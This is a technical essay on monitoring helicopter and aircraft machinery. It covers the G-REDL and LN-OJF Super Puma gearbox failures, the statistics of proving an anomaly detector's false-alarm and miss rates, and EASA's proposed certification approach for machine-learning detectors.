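A helicopter's main gearbox reduces the speed of the engines to that of the main rotor. In the Super Puma, the last part of this reduction happens in the epicyclic module, where two sets of planet gears roll around inside a fixed ring gear. Each planet gear turns on a roller bearing, and the inside of the gear is the bearing's outer track, so a crack that starts in the bearing can split the gear.

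Magnetic chip detectors in the oil catch the steel flakes that a worn bearing normally sheds, a process called spalling. The health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) measures vibration with accelerometers on the casing and reduces it to numbers called condition indicators. *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011) describes the version on G-REDL, the helicopter lost off Scotland. An amber alert called for closer observation and a red one for immediate investigation. Both appeared only on a ground computer, after someone had downloaded the helicopter's data card.

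The UK CAA made vibration monitoring compulsory in 1999 for passenger helicopters with more than nine seats. But the industry treated the monitoring as advice to maintenance staff, and the manufacturer, Eurocopter (now Airbus Helicopters), relied mainly on metal particles to reveal a damaged planet bearing. Vibration from a bearing is weak and fades with distance, and a planet gear keeps moving relative to the sensor. Monitoring works well on the tail rotor drive shaft, where the accelerometers are close to the bearings, but on G-REDL one accelerometer covered both sets of planet gears. Only 18 of the 98 indicators for the epicyclic module had alarm limits, and none of the 18 was for a bearing.

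### G-REDL: a warning that engineers misjudged

On 1 April 2009, the helicopter G-REDL was carrying 14 passengers and two pilots from an oil platform to Aberdeen when a second-stage planet gear split along a fatigue crack. A piece of it jammed between the other gears and burst the casing. The main rotor came off about 20 seconds after the oil pressure fell, and everyone on board died.

The chip detector beside the epicyclic module had first produced warnings eight days earlier.

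| Date | Chip warnings recorded | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 667 | None, because the ground computer displayed no alert |
| 25 March, first flights | 76 | Engineers saw the alert after the helicopter had left again, and withdrew it from service on its return |
| 25 March, second flights | 94 | Engineers found one particle and judged it unimportant |
| 26–31 March | 0 | Extra inspections found nothing |
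| 1 April, final minutes | 4 | None, because this detector had no cockpit warning |

The first alert was lost because the data card had not closed down properly, possibly because it was full. The ground software then showed no alerts, although anyone who opened the right menu could have seen the warnings in the data. The high warning counts don't mean there were hundreds of particles, because many warnings came 15 or 16 seconds apart, about the shortest interval the system could record. Jarvis and Sleight could not explain these warnings.

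On 25 March, the engineers found a particle measuring 2.9 by 0.8 millimetres and planned to replace the gearbox. They had also noticed an unusual vibration trend in a different gear, so they phoned the manufacturer for advice. Its specialist understood that the particles came from the main part of the gearbox, not the epicyclic module. The manufacturer told the engineers by email to check the particles against a limit of 50 square millimetres. If they found less than that and nothing else abnormal, they did not need to ground the aircraft.

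The engineers compared the particle with written descriptions in the manual and decided it was silver or cadmium plating, which the manual called unimportant. Recent maintenance also offered an innocent explanation, since particles often appeared after work on the rotor head, and this helicopter's had been worked on on 1 March. They cancelled the replacement. After the accident, a laboratory identified the particle as steel from the gear that broke.

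Correctly identifying the particle might not have saved the helicopter, because a steel particle this small required only "close monitoring" over the next 25 flying hours. The operator did much the same, checking the detectors at every return to Aberdeen, and found nothing more in 31 hours. Removing the epicyclic module and looking for more particles on a ring of magnets inside might have changed the outcome. The maintenance manual told engineers to do this if they found a particle on this detector, but they didn't, because they assumed the manufacturer's email listed everything necessary.

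An error in the ground software had produced the vibration trend that prompted the call. Jarvis and Sleight think that if the engineers had found only the particle, they would probably have followed the manual without consulting the manufacturer. The false vibration alarm therefore seems to have contributed to the mishandling of the correct alarm about the particle.

The vibration indicators gave no warning of the broken gear. Some were invalid because the software used the wrong speed ratios for the epicyclic bearings or took data from the wrong sensor. But when the manufacturer calculated new indicators from the raw vibration data, they showed only a slight rise that suggested general wear of the ring gears, and its experts would not have recommended any action. A review of other cases of spalling on the outer tracks of planet bearings found no change in vibration either.

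The cockpit microphone picked up a sign of the final break-up 3 minutes 24 seconds before the first cockpit warning: a change in the gearbox's sound, too faint for anyone to hear. HUMS did not record the change because it measured the second-stage planet bearings only about every 45 minutes, and had taken its last reading 35 minutes earlier.

The investigators made 17 recommendations. They asked the manufacturer to add another way of detecting wear, such as oil analysis, and to warn the crew when the epicyclic detector catches a particle. They also asked for clearer instructions for identifying particles, thorough examination of rejected gears, and research into better monitoring of planet bearings.

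### The UK trial of learned anomaly detection

The UK CAA had already commissioned a trial of a learned detector, which GE Aviation ran from 2004 to 2009. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) reports on the detector's development and evaluation in service. In-service evaluations are rarer than tests on old records and provide more useful evidence.

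The method works like a normal-behaviour model, with a separate model for each gearbox component. GE trained the models on condition indicators from a fleet of helicopters without known faults. Each model evaluates several indicators together instead of checking each against its own limit.

According to the conclusions that Jarvis and Sleight quote, the detector did better than the existing alarm limits in two trial periods. It highlighted problems with the helicopters and faults in the monitoring equipment. The quoted conclusions do not include the number of faults or false alarms, or the amount of extra work for engineers.

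A reliable count for gearboxes would have been hard to produce. During the trial, GE could not obtain a single workshop report on a gearbox that operators had removed for abnormal vibration or metal particles. Without such a report, nobody can tell whether the alarm was correct. GE wrote that the lack of feedback was seriously hindering development, and the accident investigators recommended that operators receive these reports promptly. After the accident, an offshore industry group nevertheless asked operators to adopt the detector as soon as possible. The CAA later extended the method to tail rotors (CAA, *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data*).

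The investigators also had GE run the detector on G-REDL's data. It found no anomaly related to the failed gear, and the second-stage readings were well within the fleet's normal range. GE had only the recorded indicators, including the faulty ones, so this doesn't prove that the gearbox's vibration contained no trace of the crack. But a neural network given the same indicators would probably have found no sign of it either.

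### LN-OJF: a fracture without a warning

On 29 April 2016, an EC 225 LP helicopter, LN-OJF, lost its main rotor at 2,000 feet while flying from an oil platform to Bergen. All 13 people on board died. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the air accident near Turøy, Øygarden municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) traced the accident to a second-stage planet gear, as in the G-REDL accident. A crack had started at a tiny pit in the bearing track, spread beneath the surface and then turned outwards through the gear.

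This helicopter had a newer HUMS with 25 accelerometers, but a single one still covered both sets of planet gears. The operator reviewed the data daily, and the manufacturer also received it. The data showed no trend, and the gearbox had been vibrating less than the fleet average. The investigators concluded that the system could not detect fatigue fractures in these gears.

The chip detectors gave no warning either, although the investigators found no sign of a malfunction. An inspection about 15 flying hours before the accident found no particles, yet three damaged areas on the gear had shed flakes with a total area of 28 square millimetres. The detection system caught only 12% of particles from the epicyclic module, and nobody fully understood this weakness until after the accident.

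If each particle has an independent 12% chance of being caught, the gear would have to shed 24 particles for a 95% chance of catching at least one. A bearing that spalls heavily might shed that many, but a crack that grows mostly below the surface might not.

The investigators found no evidence that the operator's maintenance had contributed. After G-REDL, the manufacturer had removed the ring of magnets so that more particles could reach the detectors, and had tightened the inspections and the instructions for identifying particles. The manufacturer and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both considered these measures adequate. The changes made engineers more likely to find and recognise a particle, but detection still depended on the gear shedding enough metal in time.

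Fewer than 10% of the second-stage planet gears reached their intended service life. The manufacturer did not routinely examine the rejected gears for cracks, though doing so might have revealed the problem earlier. A detector's developers also need inspection results, because they can't tell whether an alarm was correct if the operator scraps the part without inspecting it.

### Acting on a small signal

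Another case from the G-REDL investigation shows how much depends on how people respond to metal particles found in a gearbox. In 1980, a Puma crashed in Brunei after a similar gearbox failure, killing all 12 people on board. Large amounts of metal had collected on its chip detector and oil filter during the previous six weeks. Maintenance staff had misread the permitted amount because the manual used an unfamiliar metric term.

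In March 2011, engineers found small particles in the gearbox of another Super Puma, G-REDN, and at least one was made of the steel used in the planet gears. No more appeared during 25 flying hours of close monitoring. But a routine inspection 87 flying hours after the first discovery found three more particles, and the operator removed the gearbox. A planet gear had spalled in five places. Neither HUMS nor the cockpit light had given an alert.

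The clean monitoring period on G-REDN shows why the clean period on G-REDL was weak evidence of a healthy gearbox. Damage can release particles at long and irregular intervals. If no more alarms follow a correct one, the operator needs a rule for deciding whether to open the gearbox, because waiting to see whether the alarm returns is not enough.

G-REDL's operator already had such a rule, but its engineers bypassed it during the phone calls. The operator has since required staff to confirm every technical conversation with a manufacturer in writing, including what they found and which parts of the manual apply. A neural-network alarm would need an equally definite procedure, especially because an anomaly score is harder to interpret than a piece of steel. The procedure should name the inspection that follows and the person who can release the aircraft, and it should ensure that seeking a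 second opinion cannot accidentally cancel the inspection.

### Maintenance credit

A maintenance credit is official permission for monitoring to replace or postpone a required maintenance task. On G-REDL, HUMS only supplemented scheduled maintenance. Engineers still had to inspect the epicyclic chip detector every 25 flying hours and overhaul the gearbox after 3,000.

The main US guidance is a section on HUMS in the FAA's circular on certifying large helicopters, AC 29-2C, which EASA also uses as a basis for its own guidance. An applicant must define the task that monitoring will change and assess what could happen if the monitor is wrong. More serious consequences require stronger evidence. For the most critical uses, the evidence should be direct, such as real faults found in service or tests with deliberately damaged parts. The lost alert on G-REDL shows why the approval has to cover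 the whole chain, from the sensor to the ground computer and the instructions for maintenance staff. There seems to be no public count of the credits granted, so it is hard to say how often anyone has met this standard.

The Super Puma's gearbox shows what can go wrong when a safety case depends on a monitor without such evidence. The monitor had no formal credit, but the gearbox's certification assumed that a failing planet bearing would shed metal and that someone would detect the metal before the gear broke. The rules required chip detectors but set no minimum share of particles for them to catch.

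After the LN-OJF accident, EASA grounded the two affected models in June 2016 and lifted the ban that October, while Norway and the UK kept theirs until July 2017. The manufacturer withdrew the type of planet gear that had failed in both accidents, shortened the service life of the remaining type and introduced more frequent inspections. A new magnetic plug raised the share of particles captured from 12% to 50%. By the simple calculation above, five particles would then be enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

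The manufacturer estimated that engineers would now detect more than 95% of cases of spalling on the gears' bearing tracks before a failure. It put the remaining risk of an undetected gear fracture at 4.3 in a billion per flight hour. But that estimate included service records from an older model, whose gearbox has nine second-stage planet gears instead of eight. Without those records, according to the Accident Investigation Board Norway, the estimate would be 28 in a billion, more than six times as high.

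The board agreed that the measures probably reduced the risk, but it questioned relying on finding and interpreting particles of a few square millimetres to prevent a critical failure. Its 12 recommendations include a performance standard for chip detectors and more research into monitoring planet bearings. It also asked EASA to require gearboxes in which no internal failure can be catastrophic, since a sufficiently effective warning system might not be possible.

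## How much evidence would establish a detector's error rates?

A few thousand ordinary flights without a false alarm can show that a detector rarely raises one. Showing that it rarely misses a fault is much harder, because the test needs dozens of real faults and most components seldom fail. Statistical thresholds, injected faults and trials in service can each supply part of the evidence.

### The limit after a test without errors

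Suppose a detector has the same probability p of making an error on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without an error is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

When n is above 30, this is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this shortcut to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications.

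| Test without errors | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 11 normal flights, no false alarms | 23.8% false alarms |
| 29 faults, no misses | 9.8% missed |
| 299 faults, no misses | 1.0% missed |
| 2,995 normal flights, no false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |

Nanduri and Sherry's detector wrongly flagged none of 11 simulated flights, so it could still wrongly flag nearly a quarter of all flights. Showing a miss rate below 10% takes a test with 29 faults if the detector misses none, and 46 if it misses one. The masked autoencoder for turbines missed two of 22 failures, which gives an upper limit of about 26% on its miss rate, even if every detection was genuine.

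Collecting the faults can take decades. Those 22 gearbox and generator failures came from about 1,000 turbine-years of data. At that rate, 29 failures would take about 1,300 turbine-years, or 26 years at a wind farm with 50 turbines. The 29 would include both gearbox and generator failures, so the limit would not apply to either type separately.

Some faults are common enough to test a detector on. All Nippon Airways had 47 cases of compressor bearing wear in a study of 44,118 flights. At that rate, a fleet of 40 aircraft that each fly twice a day would have 29 cases in about a year, or roughly 27,000 flights.

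Software whose failure could destroy an aircraft is at the other extreme. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran continuously, the first failure would occur after 114 years on average. A detector that only suggests inspections doesn't need to be that reliable, but the requirement would be much stricter if an airline used the detector instead of inspecting a critical part.

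### Trials that are not independent

Flights by the same aircraft share sensors, and often routes and maintenance history. If a badly calibrated sensor causes a false alarm on one flight, it will probably cause another on the next. Errors then come in clusters, so a long run without any is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with a second parameter, λ, the probability that one error is followed by another. The chance of n trials without an error becomes

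(1 − p) [1 − (1 − λ)p / (1 − p)]<sup>n−1</sup>

When λ equals p, the trials are independent and the expression reduces to (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If λ is 0.9, an airline needs about 30,000 clean flights instead of 3,000 to show a false-alarm rate below one in 1,000. If λ is 1, each aircraft triggers false alarms either on every flight or on none, so 3,000 clean flights by ten aircraft amount to ten trials, and the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 26%.

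Liu and colleagues allowed for this dependence in their turbine test. To calculate the uncertainty of the scores, they resampled whole turbines with all their cases rather than single cases. This makes the intervals wider, but they reflect the uncertainty more accurately.

Salako and Zhao also studied how much confidence an assessor should have after a long test. Their example is based on the protection system of a nuclear power station, with a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. They assumed that the assessor thought there was a 5% chance that the test results were positively correlated, and calculated the lowest confidence compatible with the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulated, this confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports the same effect.

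The result arises because a very long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable, that the tests are too easy, or that whoever checks the results can't recognise a failure. More tests of the same kind can't rule out the last two explanations. Both are realistic for anomaly detectors. The test flights may all come from a mild season, and if nobody finds a worn valve, the testers will count the missed alarm as a correct result.

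### Conformal thresholds

Engineers can also choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first, then find a threshold to match. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) criticises the usual ad hoc thresholds because users can't tell how often these thresholds will flag normal data. It recommends conformal methods, which set the threshold from the ranking of anomaly scores from healthy data.

The most common version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain step by step. Engineers keep back n healthy readings that the network did not see in training, calculate their anomaly scores and sort them from lowest to highest. For a tolerated false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position

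k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The detector will then flag a new healthy reading with a probability of at most α.

This guarantee requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and only n + 1 − k of those places are above the threshold. The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, even if the network is poor.

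The largest sample that Liu and colleagues used had 6,000 healthy readings. At their α of 0.005, k is 5,971. An ordinary 99.5th percentile falls at about position 5,970, which explains why the conformal and ordinary thresholds gave identical alarms. The correction matters more in small samples. For an α of 0.001, engineers need at least 999 healthy scores. With fewer scores, k is larger than n, so there is no score at that position.

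Even when the scores are exchangeable, the guarantee is narrower than it sounds:

- It applies to single readings. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), which looks for attacks in sensor data, uses an α of 0.001 on readings taken every ten seconds and expects a false alarm about every three hours. On ten-minute turbine data, the same α would give about one false flag a week.
- It is an average over many possible sets of healthy data. With 6,000 readings and an α of 0.5%, the actual rate for one particular set would usually lie between 0.3% and 0.7%.
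- It is also an average over operating conditions. If ice affected 0.5% of readings, a detector could flag all of those and nothing else and still meet the limit.
- It doesn't cover missed faults. A detector that gave every reading a random score would satisfy it too.

Time series violate the assumption of exchangeability because readings vary with the season and each resembles the one before. Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting*, warn that split conformal methods may then miss their stated error rates. Liu and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for individual readings. At one of their wind farms, the detector flagged far more healthy readings than the chosen α allowed.

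In *Prognostics of Thermal Anomalies in Wind Turbines via Deep Learning*, Benabdesselam, Comeau and colleagues apply a deep neural network to SCADA data alone to predict whether a temperature anomaly will grow until the turbine shuts itself down. They use conformal prediction to indicate how uncertain the prediction is. These data are not exchangeable either, so an operator would have to check the stated uncertainty against later records.

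### Thresholds that adapt

When data change over time, engineers can give recent scores more weight so that the threshold follows the seasons. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest, for example, multiplying a score's weight by 0.99 for each step back in time. However long the record is, these weights never add up to more than 99, which is too little data to set a threshold for any false-alarm rate below 1%, or about 1.4 false flags a day on a turbine. The false-alarm guarantee also weakens as the data shift, by an amount engineers can't know exactly in advance.

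Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the target rate after every reading:

α<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub> + γ(α − err<sub>t</sub>)

In fault detection, err<sub>t</sub> would be 1 if the detector flagged the reading and 0 if it didn't. The step size γ sets how fast the method reacts. Each flag raises the threshold, and each unflagged reading lowers it slightly. Over T readings, the share flagged differs from α by no more than

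(max{α<sub>1</sub>, 1 − α<sub>1</sub>} + γ) / (Tγ)

This holds no matter how the data change. With the researchers' step size of 0.005 and a target of 0.5%, the difference is at most 4.6 percentage points after a month of turbine data and 0.4 points after a year. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the standard one because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

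A serious drawback of the rule for fault detection is that it treats correct flags as errors. With the same settings, if a bearing overheats and stays hot, two flags in a row push α<sub>t</sub> below zero, and the detector can't flag anything for the next 33 hours. The alarm counter of Gück and colleagues would never come near 72. Gibbs and Candès developed the rule for forecasts and tested it on stock-market volatility, where a run of errors does mean the forecast needs correcting.

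A newer method has a similar problem. In *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026) describe a method that learns which past errors are most relevant to the present and gives those more weight. With one forecasting model, its false-positive rate averaged 7.7% across seven benchmark collections, compared with 11.1% for a fixed conformal threshold, although they used the labels to choose the thresholds for this comparison. They observe that the method detects the start of an anomaly and then quickly adapts to the new state, which they consider an advantage because it reduces alarms. On a turbine, this could end the alarm while a bearing was still deteriorating. An operator could avoid this by keeping the alarm active and pausing the adaptation until someone has inspected the part.

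### Injected faults and simulation

Since real faults are scarce, researchers often create artificial ones. An engineer could take 1,000 healthy turbine records, raise the gearbox bearing temperature in each by 0.1 °C a day, and count the days until the alarm. Repeating this with faster and slower increases would give the smallest change the detector can find in time. Real records rarely allow this precision, because nobody knows exactly when the fault began.

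The test measures how well the detector finds that change in the data, not worn bearings. A real fault may also warm the oil and the neighbouring bearing, or cause the controller to reduce power. If the engineer changes only one temperature, its disagreement with the other sensors may make the fault unrealistically easy to detect. It would also be a mistake to put n = 1,000 into the formula for the upper limit, because a thousand copies of one pattern are not a thousand independent faults.

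A simulator can reproduce only the links between sensors that its designers included. Hes's system did well on simulated engines and less well on real turbines. Engineers can also damage a part deliberately and run it on a test rig, which produces real physical symptoms. But a notch cut into a gear may not grow like a natural crack, and a rig doesn't reproduce years of varied weather and loads.

Failures in these tests are more informative than successes. A detector that can't find a large, obvious injected fault is unlikely to find a subtle real one, so the test can reject bad detectors with little effort before a trial in service.

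### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the detector runs on live data and logs its alarms, but nobody acts on them and maintenance continues as before. At the end, engineers compare the log with what they found in the machines. This avoids a problem with ordinary use, where an alarm may lead to an early repair and nobody then learns whether the part would have failed.

The trial also prevents several problems with tests on old records. Before it starts, the operator should finalize the network, the threshold and the rule for combining flags, and write down what will count as a correct alarm and how much lead time is enough. Inspectors shouldn't know about the alarms, since knowing could influence what they find. They also need to inspect some machines that triggered no alarm. Otherwise the faults the detector missed will stay hidden, and it will look better than it is.

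Ten aircraft that each fly five times a day would complete 3,000 flights in two months. That may be enough for a first estimate of the false-alarm rate, but only for those aircraft in that season. The rate of missed faults takes much longer to measure, so the trial would need to cover a large fleet or concentrate on a common fault. Measuring it also depends on workshop reports, which GE could not obtain during the helicopter trial.

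A strictly silent trial could be unethical if an alarm pointed to an immediate danger. An independent engineer could watch the log and intervene under a rule agreed in advance, but the results must then list those interventions separately. Because nobody responds to the other alarms, the trial can't show whether maintenance staff would handle them well. That requires a later stage in which staff receive the alarms.

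### Drift and unfamiliar conditions

The error rates from a trial apply only while the data stay similar. Operators can monitor this with the conformal p-value, which ranks each new score against the n healthy ones:

p-value = (1 + number of healthy scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

For a healthy machine in unchanged conditions, these values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) plots them over time on a control chart. If their median falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the scores have drifted upwards, even if few have crossed the alarm threshold. A simpler check is to count flags. A turbine produces 1,008 readings a week, so an α of 0.005 should give about five flags, and 50 would need an explanation.

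Neither check can distinguish drift from a fault. Before retraining the network, an operator should therefore compare the turbine with its neighbours and inspect it if it alone has changed.

Drift monitoring takes time to reveal a change, so the software should also check whether each flight or reading falls within the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a learned system is approved to work. For a turbine, this might specify the outside temperature, wind speed, control mode and software version. The software should check combinations of variables as well as each one separately, because full power and a cold gearbox may each be normal, but not together after hours of operation. Outside the domain, the detector should report that it has no verdict, because staff could mistake the absence of an alarm for a healthy result. Operators should track how often this happens,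 since a detector that gives no verdict on a third of winter flights provides less protection in winter.

Showing that the training data cover the whole domain is difficult. In *MLEAP Final Report*, a study for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all required careful expert analysis. Their test cases were speech recognition, photographs of aircraft damage and collision avoidance, so engineers would still have to find out which methods suit sensor records.

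### Retesting after retraining

Retraining can change every weight in a network and so change its errors. Butler and Finelli discuss the same problem in conventional software. Once programmers correct a fault, the earlier tests no longer measure the reliability of the program in use, so engineers need either new tests or a mathematical model that predicts the improvement. Butler and Finelli show that such models don't reduce the testing enough for life-critical software. Salako and Zhao note that their model can't represent updates that add or remove faults.

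If an operator retrains a detector every year but needs 26 years to collect enough faults, no version will ever have a proven miss rate. The operator can still test each new version on a stored collection of past faults and healthy records before using it, to check whether it misses a fault that the old one caught. But if developers keep adjusting the network until it passes, the collection gradually becomes training data. Running the new version silently beside the old one for several weeks provides fresh evidence, at least on false alarms.

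Engineers can also test the training procedure instead of a single network. All Nippon Airways trained a new network after every compressor replacement, so its 18 detections in 47 cases measure how well the procedure works across many networks. That evidence still applies as long as the procedure stays exactly the same, and each new network needs only a brief check that its training went normally. If engineers change the inputs, the network's size or the rule for selecting healthy data, they have to collect new evidence.

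### A sample assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a safety claim to the evidence for it. One modest claim is that an airline can use a detector to prompt extra inspections without making its aircraft less safe, provided it never uses the detector to cancel or postpone an inspection. This claim requires no limit on the miss rate, because the scheduled inspections remain in place, but it does depend on four supporting claims.

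| Supporting claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The detector can't cancel or postpone a scheduled inspection | Maintenance software with no such function, and regular audits |
| Staff have time to do the extra inspections properly | A false-alarm rate from a silent trial, and continued monitoring for drift |
| The extra inspections do no harm | A procedure that doesn't disturb the part, and records of any damage |
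| Staff carry out scheduled inspections as carefully as before | The number of defects found before and after the detector's introduction |

Evidence for the first three claims is fairly easy to collect. If a silent trial showed fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 flights, an airline with 300 flights a day could expect at most about two unnecessary inspections a week. The third claim matters because opening a healthy system can introduce a fault, such as a badly refitted seal. Staff also need a clear rule for handling two warnings at once, as the G-REDL accident showed.

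The fourth claim is the weakest. After a year without an alarm, a technician may assume that a valve is sound and look at it less closely. The detector would then have weakened the inspection without formally replacing it, and its unknown miss rate would matter after all. The airline could reduce this risk by hiding the detector's status until the technician has recorded the scheduled inspection's result. Proving that the measure worked would be harder. If inspections found 20 defects in the year before the detector arrived and 15 in the year after, the drop could reflect less careful inspections, earlier repairs prompted by alarms, or chance.

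## What would aviation authorities require before an alarm informs a decision?

An airline can already use a neural network to help its analysts sort recorded flights. It would need an authority's approval and much stronger evidence to skip a required inspection because the network raised no alarm. Neither the EU nor the United States yet has binding certification requirements specific to neural networks in aviation. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed some, based on its 2024 concept paper, and these proposals are the best guide to what an authority would ask for.

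### One detector, four uses

Suppose a network scores an aircraft's bleed air system after every flight. The requirements depend on what the airline does with the score.

| Use | Who checks the result | Worst likely effect of an error | What the authority controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts flights for an analyst | The analyst, for flagged flights | Wasted time or an overlooked pattern | The airline's flight data monitoring programme |
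| Prompts an extra inspection | The engineer who inspects the part | Unnecessary work | The maintenance organisation's procedures |
| Replaces an inspection | Nobody, if there is no alarm | A faulty part stays in service | The aircraft's maintenance programme |
| Alerts the crew | The crew, often within a minute or so | A wrong action in flight | The design of the aircraft |

EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, suggests when software tools used by approved organisations, such as airlines and maintenance companies, should be qualified, meaning formally shown to be fit for their job. A tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without that check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

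By this test, acting on an alarm requires less evidence than relying on the absence of one, because the inspection that follows an alarm shows whether it was right. An airline that keeps all its scheduled inspections has a good case for light requirements, but not once it starts cancelling inspections.

Airlines can't cancel required inspections on their own. In the EU, the aviation authority approves each airliner's maintenance programme. Some tasks are also mandatory under limits set when the aircraft type was certified, and those are even harder to change.

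### Failure conditions and their probability targets

When a manufacturer installs a system on a large aircraft, its engineers list the ways the system could fail and classify each failure by how serious its effect would be. EU and US authorities use similar categories. Failures with more serious effects must be rarer.

| Category | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
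|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 (a guide only) | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

There is also a category for failures with no effect on safety. A catastrophic condition must not result from any single failure, however unlikely.

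A missed alert and a false alert may belong in different failure categories. A missed alert may be minor if other instruments show the crew the same fault. A false engine alert may be a nuisance in cruise, but if one engine has already failed and the alert leads the crew to shut down the other, they could lose the aircraft. The rules for large aircraft also require designers to minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts, so a detector that flags one healthy flight in a hundred would be poorly suited to the cockpit.

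The targets also show how demanding it is to replace an inspection. If the detector is the only protection and every missed fault leads to a failure, then approximately

failures per flight hour = new faults per flight hour × share of faults missed

If the fault develops once in 100,000 flight hours and the resulting failure would be hazardous, the detector may miss at most 1% of faults. By the calculation for error-free tests, demonstrating this requires 299 faults without a miss, which would take about 30 million flight hours to occur. A fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 33 years to accumulate them. If the failure would be catastrophic, the detector could miss at most one fault in 10,000, and the test would need nearly 30,000 faults.

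Based on test results alone, an authority is unlikely to accept a detector as the only protection against a critical failure. The airline would need another safeguard, such as a less frequent inspection or a conventional temperature limit, and would have to show that no single fault could make both fail.

### Why ordinary software assurance fits badly

For conventional software, authorities usually ask developers to follow a process that gets stricter with the assurance level, rather than to measure a failure rate. Code doesn't wear out, so its failures come from design mistakes. The main standard, DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to account for any code that no requirement explains.

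This works well for a rule such as "raise an alarm if the bearing stays above 90 °C for ten seconds". The code takes a few lines, and a reviewer can see what each line is for. At level A, testers must also show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

A neural network's code is short because it mostly multiplies, adds and applies simple functions, so data from a single flight might run almost all of it. Full test coverage would show that the arithmetic works, but not that the network recognises a sticking valve. That ability is spread over thousands of weights, and nobody can trace one weight to one requirement. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes machine-learned functions as inferred from data instead of hard-coded from requirements.

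Requirements for anomaly detectors are also hard to write. "Flag abnormal behaviour" is too vague to test. A testable version might be "warn of 90% of high-pressure valve failures at least ten flights ahead, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 flights". The detector may still find faults nobody listed, but its developers can't claim credit for detecting them without evidence.

### EASA's levels of AI

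EASA's concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, contains a first set of objectives for developers who want approval for a learned system. The paper isn't a regulation, and EASA warns that following it does not guarantee approval. Until formal rules exist, applicants can use it to prepare, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects.

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people. The descriptions below come from its 2026 paper to the Asia-Pacific authorities, and the examples are illustrations.

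| Level | Role of the system | Example for an anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without a link to decisions | Adds scores to an archive used only for statistics |
| 1 | Assists a person | Ranks flights, prompts an inspection or alerts a crew |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Reschedules an inspection while an engineer supervises |
| 3 | Works with little or no human intervention in real time | Shuts down an engine by itself |

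A system at a low level can still pose a high risk. If an engineer decides to skip an inspection because the detector raised no alarm, the system is only assisting a person, so it is Level 1, but the result could be catastrophic if the part then fails. The concept paper therefore has a separate chapter on adjusting the objectives to the risk.

In one of EASA's two maintenance examples, "Controlling corrosion by usage-driven inspections", engineers decide when to look for corrosion based on how the aircraft has been used. An error could leave corrosion growing until the next inspection, much as a missed alarm could leave a worn valve in place. The other example is software that finds damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. An inspector can look at the same image and disagree with the software, but has no such evidence to check when an inspection is postponed. EASA applied its guidelines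 only partially to these examples, so neither amounts to a model approval.

### Operational design domain

EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the learned part. A maintenance system might cover every flight by an airline's A320s, while the network inside it is approved only for certain engine types, software versions and outside temperatures. The network's domain would also have to cover uncommon but legitimate operations. For example, crews sometimes take off with the engine bleed air switched off to get more thrust, and a network trained without any such takeoffs could wrongly flag them as a valve failure.

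The developer then has to show that the data cover the domain without gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA suggests methods such as dividing the domain into boxes and checking the amount of data and the stability of the model in each. With k variables and b intervals for each, the number of boxes is

N = b<sup>k</sup>

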